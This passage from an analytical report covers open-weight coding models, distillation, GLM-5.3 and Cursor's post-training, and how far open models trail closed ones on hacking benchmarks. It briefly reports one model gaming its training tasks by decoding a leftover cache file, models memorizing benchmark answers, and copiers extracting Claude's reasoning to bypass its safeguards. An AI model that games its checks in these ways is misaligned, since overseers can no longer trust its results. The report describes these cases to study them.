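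Specialising in one codebase may be an exception, since the student can learn details of the project that the teacher has to look up each time. Shen and colleagues trained students on about 8,000 trajectories from a single project for $1,300. The student scored 52.2% to its teacher's 51.2% on tasks from Django, a web framework, and 51.1% to 48.9% on SymPy, a mathematics library. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, the student scored lower than the teacher, at 37.1% to 43.5%.

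The evidence for the student's two wins is weak. The team has low confidence in them because chance could explain margins of this size. The team also tried two other ways of filtering the data, and with either one the student would have scored below its teacher on both projects. With the longer context window, the teacher scored higher on all three projects. It seems safer to conclude that $1,300 can bring a small model roughly level with a teacher three times its size on one familiar project. The method remains untested on private code, since all three projects are public and Qwen has probably seen them.

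Shen and colleagues think reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve models at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to act as a teacher. A lab below the frontier can still copy from a stronger rival, as discussed later for GLM-5.3.

### A benchmark that lost its value

Almost all of SERA's results come from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI created in 2024. Less than a month after SERA's release, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

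Models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for a Django problem after a short hint, and every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of at least some tasks. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If the 82 problems are as close to impossible as OpenAI believes, a model that scores well above 84% has probably memorized answers to some of them.

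SERA's scores are far below that level, and comparing models built on the same base removes some of the problem, though further training could have made Qwen better at using fixes it already remembered. Tests on other tasks are more informative. Raoof and colleagues, who include SERA's first author, ran SERA on seven benchmarks. Its largest gain by far was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in Python projects. It scored 49.4% there, against 29.1% for Qwen 3-32B without the further training. It gained 8 or 9 points on tests of medical and financial tasks, but scored only 9.7% against Qwen's 7.5% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and did slightly worse than Qwen on GAIA, a test of general research questions. Raoof and colleagues' own model, trained on 100,000 examples from more varied sources, scored 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench, and averaged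 44.8% over the seven benchmarks against SERA's 28.1%.

SERA is also sensitive to its harness. It works best when tools have exactly the format used in its training, so Ai2 supplies a program that translates between SERA and Claude Code. Even with this program, SERA sometimes tries to submit its work with a tool that Claude Code does not have.

### Reinforcement learning on a small budget

In *Tmax*, six researchers from Ai2 and the University of Washington showed that a small team could manage reinforcement learning, which Shen and colleagues had considered too difficult for a team of their size five months earlier (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 27.4% for Pi and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model. A training run took one to two days on eight servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, a run would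 cost roughly $3,000 to $6,000 at SERA's price per hour. Renting the isolated environments for the agent's attempts would add about $3,150, although the team used its own.

This approach requires checks because the reward depends entirely on them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 13,565 practice tasks and a verifier for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the tasks and judged 76.4% of the verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution, so the team had it repair them. Two closed frontier models therefore contributed to the best result, though Ivison and colleagues report that a model can also improve considerably by training on tasks it generated itself.

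Much of the performance here also came from the base model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, which is free to download, scored 20.5% on a slightly later version of Terminal-Bench before this training, more than two thirds of the 29.6% it scored afterward.

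## GLM-5.3 and what a smaller lab gains from further training and copied outputs

Tmax showed that six researchers can run reinforcement learning on a small model. Z.ai, the Chinese company whose models were used to train SERA, runs it with far more staff on a model over 80 times larger. On August 14, 2026, it announced GLM-5.3, a model for coding agents. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and that "every gain comes from post-training". *GLM-5.3 Ships as the Strongest Coding Model Among Open-Weight Labs* (2026), a post by GMI Cloud, which sells access to the model, says the extra work took about a month. Comparing the two models therefore shows how much a lab can gain without paying for a new base model.

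### Scores before and after

Z.ai's model card gives the following scores. Claude Fable 5 was one of the strongest public models at the time.

| Test | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 81.0% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harder command-line work | 4.6% | 28.3% | 33.7% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software projects | 46.2% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
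| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work with several tools | 23.8% | 28.5% | 23.8% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Work from 44 occupations (a rating, not a percentage) | 1,508 | 1,769 | 1,743 |

The DeepSWE benchmark is unrelated to the DeepSWE agent mentioned earlier. GMI Cloud advertises the Terminal-Bench 3.0 result as a sixfold gain, but the ratio is large mainly because GLM-5.2 scored so low. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same training added 7 points. Likewise, Z.ai's reported 50% improvement on its own Code Bench is a rise from 23.4% to 34.5% of tasks completed.

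Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but outside tests also show that the model improved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine sets of tasks, compared with 53 for GLM-5.2 and 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to the Asian business news site KrASIA.

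The training helped less with work unlike the training tasks. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, ran GLM-5.3 on Vending-Bench 2, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. GMI Cloud reports that GLM-5.3 scored about the same as GLM-5.2 while using half the tokens. GLM-5.3 still reads only text, so it cannot check how a web page or game it has built looks.

Post-training can also add abilities that a lab did not plan for. According to GMI Cloud, Z.ai trained the model to find software vulnerabilities and expected a modest improvement. The model also became much better at exploiting them. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests this skill, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to run security checks.

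### What the extra training takes

In reinforcement learning, the model practises in environments, which are simulated workspaces with files, tools and a task. In one of Z.ai's environments, the model gets an engineer's codebase, internal documents and access to a computing cluster. It must find out why a training system runs slowly, speed it up and prove that the results are still correct. KrASIA reports that some tasks resemble several days of a senior engineer's work. According to 凤凰网's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, Z.ai used tens of times as many environments for long tasks as it had for GLM-5.2.

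Z.ai's developers could not build that many by hand, so they had AI agents turn patterns from real work into environments. A separate judge agent checks that each task has a solution, and another automated step writes the verifier without seeing the reference solution. Baseten's *GLM 5.3*, an explainer from another hosting company, says every verifier must pass three tests: it must reward the known correct solution, give no reward when the agent did nothing, and give no reward when the agent left the task unfinished. Z.ai also searches records of the model's attempts for shortcuts that earn the reward without the work. Checks matter more here than they did for SERA, because a faulty verifier trains the model to repeat the wrong behaviour.

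Training on long tasks also wastes compute unless the software is good. One attempt may take hours longer than another, and chips sit idle if every attempt must finish before the model learns from any of them. Z.ai's software updates the model without waiting for the slowest attempts. When an attempt outgrows the context window, the software summarises the history and continues. GMI Cloud reports that further engineering made training on long coding tasks more than 2.3 times as fast.

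GLM-5.3's training also includes some distillation. Several specialised teacher models, such as one for code and one for mathematics, grade the student's own output token by token. Z.ai loads the teachers' weights onto its own chips, so a closed model such as Claude cannot be one of these teachers.

The model card gives no cost for any of this, but the staff was clearly large. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model that Z.ai released in February, lists more than 180 authors. Z.ai has developed GLM models since 2021 and has close ties to Tsinghua University, where it recruits much of its staff. Even so, KrASIA reports that GLM-4.5 came out three months late, and that employees recalled researchers practically living at the office in the months before its release. A lab can buy some of what it needs. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that American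 data companies now sell training environments to Chinese labs, though the size of this trade is very uncertain.

The base model is a separate expense. Z.ai trained *GLM-5*, which is almost the same size as GLM-5.3, on 28.5 trillion tokens. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. That gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, over nine times the figure for Llama 3 8B given earlier. At the same chip efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost roughly $19 million, not counting experiments and failed runs.

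### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Z.ai has far more money than SERA's team but far less than the leading labs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways such labs might make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than its rivals, because an improvement that every lab adopts leaves their relative positions unchanged.

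Smaller labs do invent useful methods. GLM-5 uses one from DeepSeek that saves compute by having the model attend only to the most relevant parts of a long text. But Epoch AI doubts that smaller labs invent faster than larger ones overall. Testing ideas takes compute, and some ideas help mainly in very large training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

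Other teams can copy a new method quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, within months of OpenAI's first one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and others reverse-engineer the advance, and finds that each catch-up takes about half as long as the one before.

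A lab that learns a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leading labs keep improving during that time. The leading labs can also copy in return, especially from labs that publish their work. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research.

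Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three. It needs little data, about 4 billion tokens in the case of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3's price as $4.40 per million output tokens, so generating that much text would cost about $17,600. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output, and Epoch AI compares the results on two competition mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

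| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The measured effects of distillation vary widely across MATH, AIME and GPQA, none of which involves an agent. The smallest student scores 13 points below its teacher on MATH but 51 points below it on AIME, so MATH alone would understate how much ability is lost. Epoch AI estimates that, to reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times less on MATH.

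There is little evidence across broader sets of tasks. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of four, for example, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would still be 2.5 times behind. The reduction can be much larger for a builder who wants only one narrow skill.

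A distilled model may also do well mainly on the tests its makers had in mind, and a leading lab can keep its best model from the public. For agents, the most important limit is probably that skill at long tasks comes largely from trial and error. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) argues that post-training now depends more on a model's own experience than on finding the smartest teacher. A lab that copies a rival's outputs still has to build training environments and run the training.

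In the Interconnects article, Lambert therefore gives more weight to timing than to distillation in explaining GLM-5.3. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months, so public comparisons set a new Chinese model against older American ones. This explanation seems plausible, but Z.ai has not disclosed the data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders cannot rule out that some of it came from a rival's model.

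### The accusation against three Chinese labs

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of copying Claude on a large scale. It did not accuse Z.ai. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

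MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and tool use. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on a wider range of agent skills, and DeepSeek had over 150,000. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it took to distil R1.

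DeepSeek may have gained more from these exchanges than one would expect from their number. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes good training text. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and a lab can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that copiers sometimes have Claude generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. A lab can therefore use a rival's model for reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

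Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and reports from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records or any reply from the three labs.

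Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these labs, and the same post uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. The account records may well show that the labs collected Claude's output, but they cannot show how much that output improved the labs' models. They are therefore weak support for Anthropic's further claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Distillation is also a normal technique, which leading labs use to make cheaper versions of their own models. According to Fortune (2026), part of the dispute is over where standard industry practice begins.

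Copying is hard to stop because each request can look ordinary. A prompt that asks for careful data analysis becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic built software to detect such patterns and requests meant to extract Claude's reasoning. It tightened identity checks for education, security research and startup accounts, which the copiers had exploited most. It also shares warning signs with other labs and cloud providers, and is working on ways to make Claude's output less useful for training without making it worse for customers.

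These defences seem incomplete. In August, six months later, Lambert pointed to a recent paper with simple methods for extracting the reasoning of frontier models, and wondered why American labs were asking the government for help instead of fixing the weakness faster. The main misuse concern is that a copied model may acquire a skill without the original's safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely.

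### Cursor's agent on Moonshot's base

A company can also, without deception, start from a rival's released weights. Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI code editor, released an agent model called Composer 2 in March 2026. After users noticed references to Kimi, the company confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor vice president, about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base had required. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, built on the same base, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%, more than five times the base's share.

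Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of text that was mostly code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning in a copy of its own product, with the same harness and tools that customers use. The model's score on CursorBench, a test Cursor made from its engineers' real work, rose from 36.0% to 61.3%, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5.4. Its score on Terminal-Bench rose from 47.3% to 61.7%.

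On a third test, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and 73.0% in Moonshot's own report, so the gain is 8.6 points by the first score and 0.7 points by the second. As with GLM-5.3, the further training helped most with work that resembled the practice tasks.

Few companies could repeat what Cursor did. It trained on GPUs in three regions and wrote its own low-level chip software. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the model for the practice attempts. Cursor already had a platform, built for its product, that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at once.

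For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer must rebuild it so that the program's original tests pass. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model found ways around some of these tasks. Once, it recovered part of the deleted code by decoding a leftover cache file. Cursor caught such cases with monitoring agents, so even a builder with ready-made tests has to pay for supervision.

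The compute shares probably understate what Moonshot contributed. If they cover only the training runs behind the final model, they leave out Moonshot's experiments and failed attempts. Cursor also needed a capable model to start its training from, and it chose Moonshot's after comparing several models' coding knowledge.

### The supply of free base models

Like Ai2, Cursor built on a base model that another company had paid for and chosen to release. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot, which made Cursor's base model, relied partly on Claude's outputs. Z.ai paid for its own base model but used methods that DeepSeek had published.

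Companies can stop releasing their models openly. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases and that Meta had wavered over whether to open its next models, while Baidu had moved towards open releases after DeepSeek-R1's success. Many of the most capable open models now come from a few Chinese labs, as VentureBeat points out, so a change of policy at those labs would affect builders everywhere.

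Such a change would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, and further training can still improve an existing base a good deal, as GLM-5.3 shows. Z.ai believes it may be far from the limit of its own base. Cursor seems less willing to rely on an old base and is now training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute and a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100 chips.

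## How far downloadable models trail and what they cost to run

Builders who rely on open-weight models are limited to the best one released. The usual measure of their disadvantage is the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Estimates of this lag from 2026 differ by several months. Hacking is the most carefully tested capability because the British and American governments both test it.

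### Short tasks and a 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first part of the test had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering compiled programs. AISI graded them by the experience a human would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

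GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI got the same pairings with its full set of 96 tasks and a larger budget of 50 million tokens per task.

The second part was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent started with access to the network and had to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Most models made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

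GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the leaders in hacking even when new. AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was probably more than seven months behind on the long exercise.

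Long tasks may show a larger gap because small differences in per-step reliability compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 32 steps in a row 72% of the time, while one at 95% finishes 19% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because real agents can retry a failed step. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sticking to a long plan.

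AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly worse than they are.

The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have shrunk. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

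### Other measurements

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. Across all subjects, it rates GLM-5.2 equal to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

These averages hide large differences between subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both came out in the two months before GLM-5.2:

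| CAISI's test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

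GLM-5.2 was barely behind on the science questions but far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. A private test can't leak into training data, which may explain part of the difference. PortBench is also harder, so it leaves more room for a gap to show.

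Epoch AI finds nearly the reverse of CAISI's pattern, with a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That gap is 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking scores that the closed leaders had reached 6 to 7 months before. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also gives a lag of about 7 months on reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

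*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest of the main estimates of the lag, about three months, using an index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by task length instead, using METR's time horizons. It finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Mozilla also estimates that the closed leaders' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If their horizon doubled every four months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long. The difference in what the models can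 do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leaders | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
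| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of the first index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. Epoch AI's index includes research-level mathematics, where Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Both estimates are valid, but the first is more relevant to a builder who wants a coding agent.

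The estimates also measure the lag on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka's figure of 93 days includes the 29 days since then, because the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. This might also explain some of the disagreement over hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the 6 to 7 months as the distance from "today's best open-weight model" to earlier closed ones. If "today" means October, GLM-5.3 had already been out for about two months, and its lag at release was closer to AISI's four months.

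The measured lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only models the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI and CAISI also test restricted models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had been using a version of it since February 24. Counting from that date would add six weeks to any lag behind it.

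Finally, the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level with 153.5 in November 2025, so the lag was at least five months. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. A difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag is therefore probably not meaningful.

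### Looking back and looking forward

All these figures measure how long ago the closed leaders were at the level of today's best open-weight model. Someone worried about a new closed model needs to know how long an open-weight model will take to match it. On Raschka's index, for example, the 93-day lag is the time since a closed model first reached 337, the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and until an open-weight model reaches that score, the time it will take can only be forecast.

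The two lags differ when the leaders suddenly improve. They would be the same if open-weight models repeated the leaders' progress a fixed number of months later. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar ones.

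In July, scaling01 tried to forecast when Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview in general ability. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, against 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. If each lab's trend continued, Moonshot would reach 161 about 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's announcement and Z.ai after 8.8 months. The trend for all the leading Chinese models together gave 11 months. The uncertainty ranges for the three forecasts span 6.6 to 14.4 months. With this method, the forecast lag was roughly twice the lag measured by looking back.

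Forecasts of whether open-weight models will ever catch up also depend on the index used. In scaling01's projections, the trend lines for China and the US never meet on Epoch AI's index, but Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models double their time horizon every 3.9 months, and if the rates in its figures held, they would catch up even earlier, in less than a year. All these forecasts extend short trends, so none deserves much confidence.

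Open-weight models caught up in hacking faster than scaling01's general forecast predicted. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3, up from GLM-5.2's 21.4%, and Z.ai then reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to stress the danger of open weights. The security company Irregular was more reserved. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was a record for an open-weight model but still behind the leading closed ones.

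The clearest measure of how far open-weight models trail is AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, so an open-weight model took about five months to reach the same level of hacking. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held, even though the leading models made a large jump in the meantime.

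### What a run costs through a provider

An older model can also be much cheaper to use. AISI calculated the cost of its tests from the prices that each developer advertises:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run | About $85 | About $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per short task, Opus 4.6 against GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | | $6.12 | |
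| Cost per short task, Opus 4.5 against V4-Pro | | $12.50 | | $0.28 |

The per-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. This means they compare prices for equal results, but only on tasks that were easy for both models, and they exclude the cost of failures. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, whose prices may differ.

For the price of one Opus run, a builder could run V4-Pro 71 times. This is a good trade if V4-Pro can do the task and success is partly luck. Extra runs help much less if the model always gets stuck at the same step, and V4-Pro made the least progress through the network of the four models compared.

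The newest open-weight models offer smaller savings. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's launch prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

These prices also suggest that an agent's tokens are mostly input, which matters for anyone who wants to run a model at home. If GLM-5.2 costs the same as GLM-5.3, $4.40 per million output tokens, $46 would buy at most 10.5 million of them, even if all the input were free. At least 89% of the 100 million tokens in a run must have been input, and at these prices most of that input was probably cached text from earlier rounds.

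### Fitting a model into memory

A builder who wants to avoid providers altogether needs a machine with enough memory for the whole model. The amount is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter, and users can round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller and faster relative of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, and with eight bits to a byte, the parameters take 320 billion × 4 / 8 = 160 billion bytes, or 160 gigabytes (GB).

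| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | About 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 700 GB | 350 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The size of GLM-5.3 comes from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The machine also needs some memory for the conversation, and more as the conversation grows.

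The programming blogger jyn points to Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer that starts at about $9,500 with 256 GB of memory. It can hold GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits with 96 GB to spare, but it can't hold that model at 8 bits, or GLM-5.3 at all.

Rounding to 8 bits seems to do little harm. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, which is apparently how Z.ai serves it to customers, and got the same scores Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks. Rounding to 4 bits discards more, and small errors could matter more over a long task. The hacking results above are for the full GLM-5.3. Jyn had no scores for Flash but expects it to do about as well or slightly worse.

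The larger models need a server. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, including NVIDIA's H200, which has 141 GB of memory. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, enough for GLM-5.3 at 8 bits but not for Kimi K3 even at 4 bits. At the November 2026 prices mentioned earlier, $5.29 to $6.35 per chip per hour, renting such a server costs about $1,000 to $1,200 a day, so eight to ten days' rental would cost as much as buying the desktop.

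The best open-weight models won't fit on a single desktop, so someone with only that hardware is further behind than the usual estimates suggest. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. A desktop user still has control over the model, because a developer's safeguards do not bind anyone who holds the weights.

### What one machine can do

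Speed is the other limit. Jyn cites a user who ran GLM-5.3 Flash at around 20 tokens per second on an NVIDIA chip costing about $6,000. For the Mac Studio, jyn guesses 30 tokens per second, or 45 with better software. Nobody had measured the Mac Studio's speed because it was not yet on sale.

At 45 tokens per second, writing 100 million tokens, the limit for one of AISI's network runs, would take

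100,000,000 / 45 ≈ 2.2 million seconds ≈ 26 days.

At 20 tokens per second it would take 58 days.

A real run with the same total would be much shorter, because most of its tokens are input. A model has to write one token at a time, since each depends on the one before, and the machine must fetch the parameters it uses from memory again for every token. It can read many tokens at once. Text from earlier rounds takes almost no time if the machine has kept the processed version in memory. The time for a run is then roughly

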